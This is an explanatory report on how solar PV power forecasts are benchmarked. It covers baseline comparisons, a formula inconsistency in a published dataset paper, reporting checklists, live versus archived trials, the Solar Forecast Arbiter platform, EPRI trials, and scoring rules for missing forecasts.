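On three other datasets, the ensemble was also compared with a matched baseline, trained on the same inputs and months as the ensemble. At a plant in Las Vegas, the ensemble's lead was 4.1% over the boosting model trained on the earlier months and 1.1% over the matched baseline. On Australian rooftops, the lead fell from 2.2% to 1.6%. On German households, it rose from 2.7% to 4.4% because the matched baseline did worse than the one trained on less data. Only the German result remained significant after a correction for six comparisons, and it was measured against the weaker of the two baselines.

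The comparison should also include computing time. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues replaced one of four networks with boosted trees, which lowered the error by 1.7% but made single forecasts nearly five times slower. At 70 milliseconds each, the slower version would still be fast enough for a forecast every 15 minutes. The slowdown could matter more to an operator who has thousands of plants or runs the model on a small device at the inverter.

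### A formula that can't match its results

Written descriptions of a test can contain mistakes that nobody can resolve without the code. R²Energy reports a "qualification rate", the share of forecasts accurate enough for grid operation. Sheng and colleagues set a tolerance τ of 0.25, and their formula counts a forecast as a pass if

|error| ≤ 1 − τ

This allows errors of up to 0.75 of capacity. A forecast of 8 MW for the 10 MW farm would pass if the farm delivered 0.5 MW.

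The published results contradict the formula. For one-hour forecasts in Anhui, the physical baseline has an RMSE of 0.1725 and a qualification rate of 86.41%, so 13.59% of its forecasts fail. Let p be the share of forecasts with an error above 0.75. Each of them contributes more than 0.75² = 0.5625 to the sum of squared errors, and the others contribute at least zero. The mean squared error is therefore at least p × 0.5625, which gives

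p ≤ 0.1725² / 0.5625 = 0.053

At most about 5% of the forecasts can fail, so the qualification rate must be at least 94.7%. A failure rate of 13.59% would require an RMSE of at least 0.28. If the two published numbers cover the same hours, they can't both be right under the printed formula.

With a limit of 0.25 instead of 0.75, up to 48% of the forecasts could fail, so the published rate is possible. The code probably used 0.25. The formula may be missing "one minus", because "one minus the error is at least 0.75" is the same condition as "the error is at most 0.25".

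The ranking of models in R²Energy may be unaffected, but a team that reproduced the baseline perfectly and scored it with the printed formula would get at least 94.7%, and might mistakenly report an eight-point improvement over the original. The bidirectional LSTM's 72-hour forecasts also have identical errors, qualification rates and standard deviations in Anhui and Shanxi, to the last digit. This looks like a copying mistake, which could be checked against the code or stored forecasts.

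### What to publish with a result

Yang's ROPES guideline put reproducibility first in 2019, but authors still often release less than they promise. Khan and colleagues recommend recording the data and software versions, code, random seed and complete results of every run, yet they share their own code only on request. The PVDAQ study describes its settings in unusual detail but had no public code repository when it was published.

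If researchers can release only one thing besides the paper, it should be every forecast with its issue time. Others can then compare two models that never appeared in the same paper, or run a significance test that the paper left out. The files are small. The PVDAQ study's test has 29,211 issue times with 16 lead times each, or about 470,000 numbers per model, which fit into two megabytes. Others would still need the code to check whether test data leaked into training.

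| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Data version | The name, version and download date of every dataset, with a checksum for each file |
| Exclusions | Every hour left out of training or scoring, the reason, and the number of such hours at each plant |
| Issue times | The issue time and lead times of each forecast, and the assumed delay of each input |
| Inputs | Every variable that each model received, baselines included, and whether a pretrained model had further training |
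| Tuning budget | The number of settings tried and the time spent for each model, baselines included, and the data used to choose between them |
| Seeds | The score of every training run, including failed ones |
| Errors by lead time and plant | A full table, with the error of the reference forecast beside each value |
| Intervals | The gap to the strongest baseline with a 95% interval, the block length, the number of comparisons, and the smallest gap that matters, set before scoring |
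| Stored forecasts | Every test forecast from every model, with its issue time and target time |
| Code | The scripts for cleaning, training and scoring, with software versions |
| Compute | The hardware, the training time, and the time needed for one forecast |

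## Who should run the benchmark, and should it use archived or live data?

Even when a paper's forecasts and code are public, readers have to trust that nobody looked at the test period while building the model. A live test removes most of that doubt, because participants submit their forecasts before the outcomes exist. For the 10 MW farm, each company would upload tomorrow's 24 numbers by 10:00 today, and the organisers' server would record when the file arrived. The organisers would compute the errors once the meter readings came in. In an archived test, the companies would forecast days in 2025 that are already over.

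### What each kind of test costs

Möhrlen and colleagues consider a test on historical data cheap and a live trial of a whole portfolio expensive, though they consider the live trial the best guide to the errors a buyer will see in practice. An archived test can also cover several years at once and be repeated exactly for later models. Its weaknesses are leakage and repeated tuning, which careful splits reduce but can't rule out.

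Another difficulty is that a commercial provider's archive may not contain the forecasts its customers received at the time. Luffman (2024), in *How we did it*, advises most customers of the forecasting company Solcast against live trials and offers them a four-year archive to test instead. But the archive reflects all the company's latest improvements, so Solcast has apparently recomputed the old forecasts with newer models. The archive is a fair test of the present product only if nobody used data from those four years to develop the improvements, which a customer can't check.

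Solcast sells this archive, so its advice is not neutral, but live trials are slow. Luffman describes a trial with 12 weeks of forecasts that still had no final report 23 months after the invitation. Möhrlen and colleagues estimate that a trial for a portfolio under 500 MW usually takes significant staff time for about six months. Below 100 MW, a trial with many participants can easily cost more than a year's forecasting contract. They advise these smaller buyers to choose a provider by its methods and experience, and to sign a contract that rewards accuracy and makes switching easy. The owner of the 10 MW farm is in this group. A public benchmark would be especially useful to buyers who can't afford their own test.

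Nobody can repeat a live test exactly. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit US research organisation, completed six-month trials with two utilities, CPS Energy in 2014 and Southern Company in 2016. EPRI's *Solar Power Forecasting for Grid Operations* reports that the best day-ahead forecasts had an average error of 6% to 8% of capacity in the first trial and 5% to 5.4% in the second. EPRI concludes that forecasting appears to have improved, but notes that the plants, site conditions and available data differed. Scoring the same fixed reference forecast in both trials would have shown roughly how much easier the second was to forecast.

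Organisers can get some of the benefits of both designs by storing everything from a live test, including each input with its arrival time. When the live year ends, they can publish this record as an archived test with real data delays, which most archives lack. HEFTCom2024, the contest on British wind and solar power, did part of this by publishing every submitted forecast. Models tested later should be listed separately, since their developers could have seen the outcomes.

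### The Solar Forecast Arbiter

The Solar Forecast Arbiter is the most complete attempt at a neutral platform for such tests. The University of Arizona developed it with partners including EPRI and Sandia National Laboratories. Its budget was small. The U.S. Department of Energy's *University of Arizona (Solar Forecasting 2)* lists an award of $999,364 and a university contribution of $145,524.

*The Solar Forecast Arbiter* (Holmgren and Sharp, 2020) describes a system in which a plant owner enters the plant's location, tilt and capacity, uploads measurements and chooses who may see them. Forecasting companies download the measurements and upload forecasts by fixed cut-off times. Every organisation first signs the same data use agreement, so the parties don't have to negotiate a new contract for each trial.

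The software checks the measurements before it scores forecasts. According to Hansen, Holmgren and colleagues (2019) in *The Solar Forecast Arbiter*, it flags irradiance more than 10% above the clear-sky value. It also looks for readings that follow a nearly straight line. The line is flat if the meter has stuck and usually slopes if someone has filled a gap by interpolation. An inverter at its limit also produces a flat line, so the design calls for a separate check for clipping, along with checks for curtailment and misaligned trackers.

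According to Solar Forecast Arbiter's *Benchmark Forecasts*, the platform bases its day-ahead reference forecasts on the cloud cover predicted by public US weather models. It converts the cloud cover into irradiance in five-minute steps, calculates AC power if the owner has supplied the plant's details, and averages the result to hours. Because this physical model chain uses free inputs, a company that can't beat it adds little to the weather agency's public forecasts.

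The platform then produces a report in a standard layout, with error tables, plots and a summary of missing data. The user still chooses the dates, error measures and filters, so two reports can differ as much as two papers do, although readers know how the software computed the RMSE. The Arbiter is better described as a tool for running tests than as a benchmark. Its developers planned something closer to a benchmark, in which companies would anonymously submit forecasts for the same sites over several years, but Hansen and colleagues listed this only as a stretch goal.

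When the grant ended in 2022, EPRI took over the platform. Anyone who signs the agreement can still use it for free, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Solar Forecasting Platform Helps Grid Operators Plan Energy Mix* (2022), and paying subscribers also get support, training and the ability to create reference forecasts. EPRI renamed it Forecast Arbiter and has run contests and a trial on it, but Solar Forecast Arbiter's *Publications* lists no paper or talk after January 2022.

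### What the trials on the platform found

| Event | Forecast period | Sites | Participants | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Forecasting Prize | 4 weeks, February–March 2022 | 10 | 18 | Day-ahead solar, probabilistic |
| Net Load Forecasting Prize | 4 weeks, summer 2023 | 4 | About 70 | Day-ahead net load, probabilistic |
| EPRI's utility trial | 12 weeks, July–September 2023 | 4 scored | 9 | PV output, point forecasts |

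The Solar Forecasting Prize was meant to bring more people to the platform. The contest's HeroX page, *Solar Forecasting Prize*, lists 214 teams, but Larson (2022), in *Solar Forecast Arbiter Performance, Lessons Learned and Next Steps*, counts only 18 that submitted forecasts. Larson, who works at EPRI, says the challenges included the learning curve for participants and the task of issuing forecasts operationally. Five teams won $50,000 each, and two runners-up won $25,000 each.

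The result is weak evidence about PV forecasting. The judges also considered each team's commercialisation plan, so the list of winners is not a ranking by forecast error. American-Made Challenges' *American-Made Solar Forecasting Prize Anticipated Site List* includes irradiance stations, such as those in Seattle and Salt Lake City, which have no PV plant to forecast. Four weeks contain only seven to nine independent spells of weather.

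The Net Load Forecasting Prize followed a year later, with up to $600,000 in prize money. Net load is electricity demand minus the output of customers' own solar panels and other small generators. American-Made Challenges' *Net Load Forecasting Prize Results* reports that teams submitted forecasts on 28 consecutive days and that the organisers ranked them by average CRPS skill against a benchmark forecast. HeroX's *Net Load Forecasting Prize* describes this benchmark as a persistence ensemble for the time of day. The contest was a clean live test, but a team could do well by predicting air conditioning use better than solar output. HEFTCom2024 had a similar drawback because its portfolio included wind.

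EPRI's utility trial is the most relevant to PV output. Solcast (2024), one of the nine participants, counts five large plants, while Larson (2024), in *Operational Forecasting Trends and Challenges*, lists four, with AC capacities of 130, 50, 20 and 0.2 MW, all in the south-eastern United States. According to Solcast, EPRI left one plant out of the final scores because its configuration had changed unexpectedly, which explains the difference.

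The companies forecast on five schedules. The day-ahead forecast was due by 05:00 for the whole next day, so the lead time for noon was 31 hours. The others were due 60, 150 or 270 minutes before the forecast hour, and the 60-minute forecasts were tested at both 5-minute and 15-minute resolution. Errors were higher at 60 minutes than at 150, which Solcast attributes to the finer resolution. A reader who didn't know the resolutions would conclude that forecasts are more accurate at longer lead times.

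Solcast reports that it had the lowest error overall and on four of the five schedules. Its announcement doesn't give the runner-up's error, so the size of its lead is unknown. That matters because Larson's charts show that the best day-ahead forecaster changed during the trial. Twelve summer weeks contain 21 to 28 independent spells of weather, and a different summer, or a winter, might well have produced a different winner. Larson also points out that even the best forecasts missed ramps.

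EPRI identified the companies only by code names, such as Ruby and Pearl. Anonymity attracts companies that fear a public defeat, which EPRI calls a key barrier to participation in earlier trials. But it also means that the public hears mostly from winners, because the other companies have little reason to publicize their rankings. After the 2016 trial, Clean Power Research's *SolarAnywhere FleetView forecasts top EPRI study* announced that the company's product had come first among 12 vendors.

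Anonymity in the 2016 trial also allowed one company to enter several forecasts under different aliases, and each extra entry gave it another chance to come first by luck. It would be better if the organisers of a public benchmark knew who the participants were, limited each to one entry per track, and published the names when the test closed. Some companies would stay away, but readers would learn how every participant ranked.

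### Rules for a fair live test

The rules that Möhrlen and colleagues wrote for IEA Wind Task 36 first require every participant to start and stop on the same fixed dates, because a company that joins two weeks late faces different weather. A fixed end date also prevents the organisers from stopping, perhaps unintentionally, when their favourite is ahead. If the leader changes from week to week, as in EPRI's trial, the stopping date could decide the winner.

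The organisers must also set delivery times and enforce them. Möhrlen and colleagues warn against processing the forecasts in batches or only at the end of a live trial. They say this invites cheating, and that in most cases some participants do cheat. The server should copy each file at the deadline so nobody can replace it afterwards.

A one-week rehearsal finds technical faults before they affect the scores, and a two-week question period lets participants clear up ambiguities, with every answer shared with all of them. If the trial lasts more than three months, the organisers should send out at least one interim report with anonymised scores. In EPRI's trial, the companies saw their scores every day, and Solcast checked its model against newer measurements a couple of times. This does no harm to a live test, since nobody can tune a model to measurements that don't exist yet, but the final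 score may cover more than one version of a system.

### Who gains from a missing forecast?

A company can improve its average score by sending no forecast on days that look difficult, which weather forecasts often reveal in advance. The Task 36 remedy drops the skipped days for everyone, so all companies are compared on the same days, but it doesn't remove the incentive to skip.

Suppose a test has 80 easy days and 20 hard ones. Company A has an average error of 4% of capacity on easy days and 14% on hard days. Company B has 4.5% and 10%, so B is better over the full test. Now suppose A withholds its forecasts on 15 of the hard days. The table is based on a simple reference forecast with an error of 16% on hard days, and an average output of 24% of capacity on those days.

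| What the organisers do | Company A's error | Company B's error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is missing | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| Score each company on the days it submitted | 4.6% | 5.6% |
| Drop the 15 days for both | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| Fill the gaps with zero output | 7.5% | 5.6% |
| Fill the gaps with the simple reference | 6.3% | 5.6% |

Dropping the days for both A and B narrows A's false lead but still puts A first. Ten withheld days would be enough for a tie. A has in effect chosen B's test days, and B can't undo this by being reliable.

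Scoring only the periods that every company forecast also wastes data when nobody cheats. If nine companies each miss a random 3% of periods, only 76% of the periods remain. If a company quit halfway, no later periods could be scored for anyone unless the organisers removed that company entirely.

Filling in a missing forecast removes the incentive to withhold it if the company could have submitted the fill itself, because withholding then gives it no new option. The Solar Forecast Arbiter lets organisers exclude missing forecasts, fill them with zero or repeat the last valid value. Filling with zero penalises a company heavily on a sunny day but only mildly when snow covers the panels. Repeating the last value works for an hour-ahead forecast in the middle of the day. But the last value of a day-ahead forecast is for the hour before midnight, so repeating it would give zero for the whole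 next day.

The mix of persistence and climatology is a better substitute for missing forecasts, because a competent model beats it on most kinds of day. A strong baseline would reward a weak company for withholding its forecasts on hard days. If the substitute had an error of only 12% on those days, withholding forecasts would improve A's score from 6.0% to 5.7%.

Accidental failures still happen, for example when a server crashes ten minutes before the deadline. EPRI's trial penalised missed forecasts heavily but let companies submit early and update until the deadline, according to Solcast. A company could upload a rough forecast the evening before as a backup. The organisers should also publish the share of forecasts each participant missed, since buyers need to know that too.

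### A bank of datasets and an open home

In *What drives the accuracy of PV output forecasts?*, Nguyen and Müsgens propose three steps towards a permanent benchmark. The first is a standard set of error measures, starting with MAE and RMSE, with formal instructions for calculating and normalising them. The second is a bank of standard datasets. A committee would open at least two initially, and plant owners and researchers would add more later under published criteria. The third is an open platform, preferably run by leaders from both universities and industry, which could begin with competitions and move on to quarterly or annual rankings.

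They argue that plant owners who contribute data get the work of researchers all over the world for free. That may persuade some owners despite the commercial risks. The proposal also doesn't specify which data a model may use at the issue time, and researchers could repeatedly tune their models to a bank of public datasets, as with any other archive. Quarterly rankings need care because a quarter covers only one season. The organisers could publish rankings every three months but always score the latest twelve months.

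A more recent paper, *Towards a transparent and reproducible evaluation framework of commercial solar forecasting solutions* (Yezeguelian, Carrière and colleagues, 2024), proposes using only archived data. Companies would produce forecasts for past dates and score them against open measurements with shared code, so that anyone could repeat the evaluation. They would also report separate results for clear, overcast and changeable skies. This would be much cheaper than a live trial, but companies may already have trained their models on the open measurements, and they would be producing the forecasts long after the event. A short live round each year would show whether the archived scores are believable.

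### Why no benchmark has become the standard

Most people who buy or sell solar forecasts already test them, but privately. Luffman writes that Solcast's customers and prospective customers conduct many hundreds of evaluations a year. Each is done for one buyer, and neither the buyer nor the seller has much reason to publish the results.

Data ownership is a large part of the problem. A utility that owns all its plants can share their data fairly easily. A grid operator usually holds data that belong to many plant owners, each with its own restrictions, and Möhrlen and colleagues warn that the necessary agreements can delay a trial substantially or change its scope. Paying owners for their data works, but it is slow. The U.S. Department of Energy opened a competition for plant data in June 2023 and announced the final winners in January 2024.

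Public funding has favoured new projects over upkeep. The two prize contests on the Arbiter offered up to $975,000 for eight weeks of forecasts, nearly as much as the grant that built the platform, but neither produced an ongoing test. After the grant ended, the platform depended on EPRI and its subscribers, who mainly need help with their own forecasts. They have good reason to pay for private trials, but less reason to fund a public ranking that would mostly benefit people who pay nothing.

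Buyers also have different needs, and the most accurate forecast isn't always the one they should buy. Suppose a utility has a forecast whose error has a standard deviation of 10% of capacity, and it can average this with one of two others. The first is equally accurate, and its errors have a correlation of 0.9 with those of the existing forecast. The second is less accurate, with an error of 11%, but the correlation is only 0.5. Averaging with the first gives an error of 9.7%, and averaging with the second gives 9.1%. Möhrlen and colleagues consider the accuracy of an additional provider less important than how its errors correlate with those of the others. They also advise against relying solely on a provider with more than 30% of a market, because errors that many traders share raise the cost of balancing.

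An official standard may settle some of the method. The IEA Wind's *Recommended Practice on Renewable Energy Forecast Solution Selection* page reports that the group began working with the International Electrotechnical Commission in June 2023 to develop a standard for renewable energy forecasting, and that the commission's working group accepted the project that October. The standard can define how to compute an error or handle a late file, but someone still has to find the plants, keep the server running and answer questions.

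That operator should not sell forecasts and should have lasting agreements with plant owners. EPRI comes closest in the United States. It has run solar forecast trials since 2014 and already has the software, although its results serve its member utilities first. A European operator would need plants in several countries, because a ranking from the south-eastern United States may not hold in Scotland or Spain. The operator also needs a budget for several years. The prize money from those eight weeks would probably cover much of that, because most of the software already exists.
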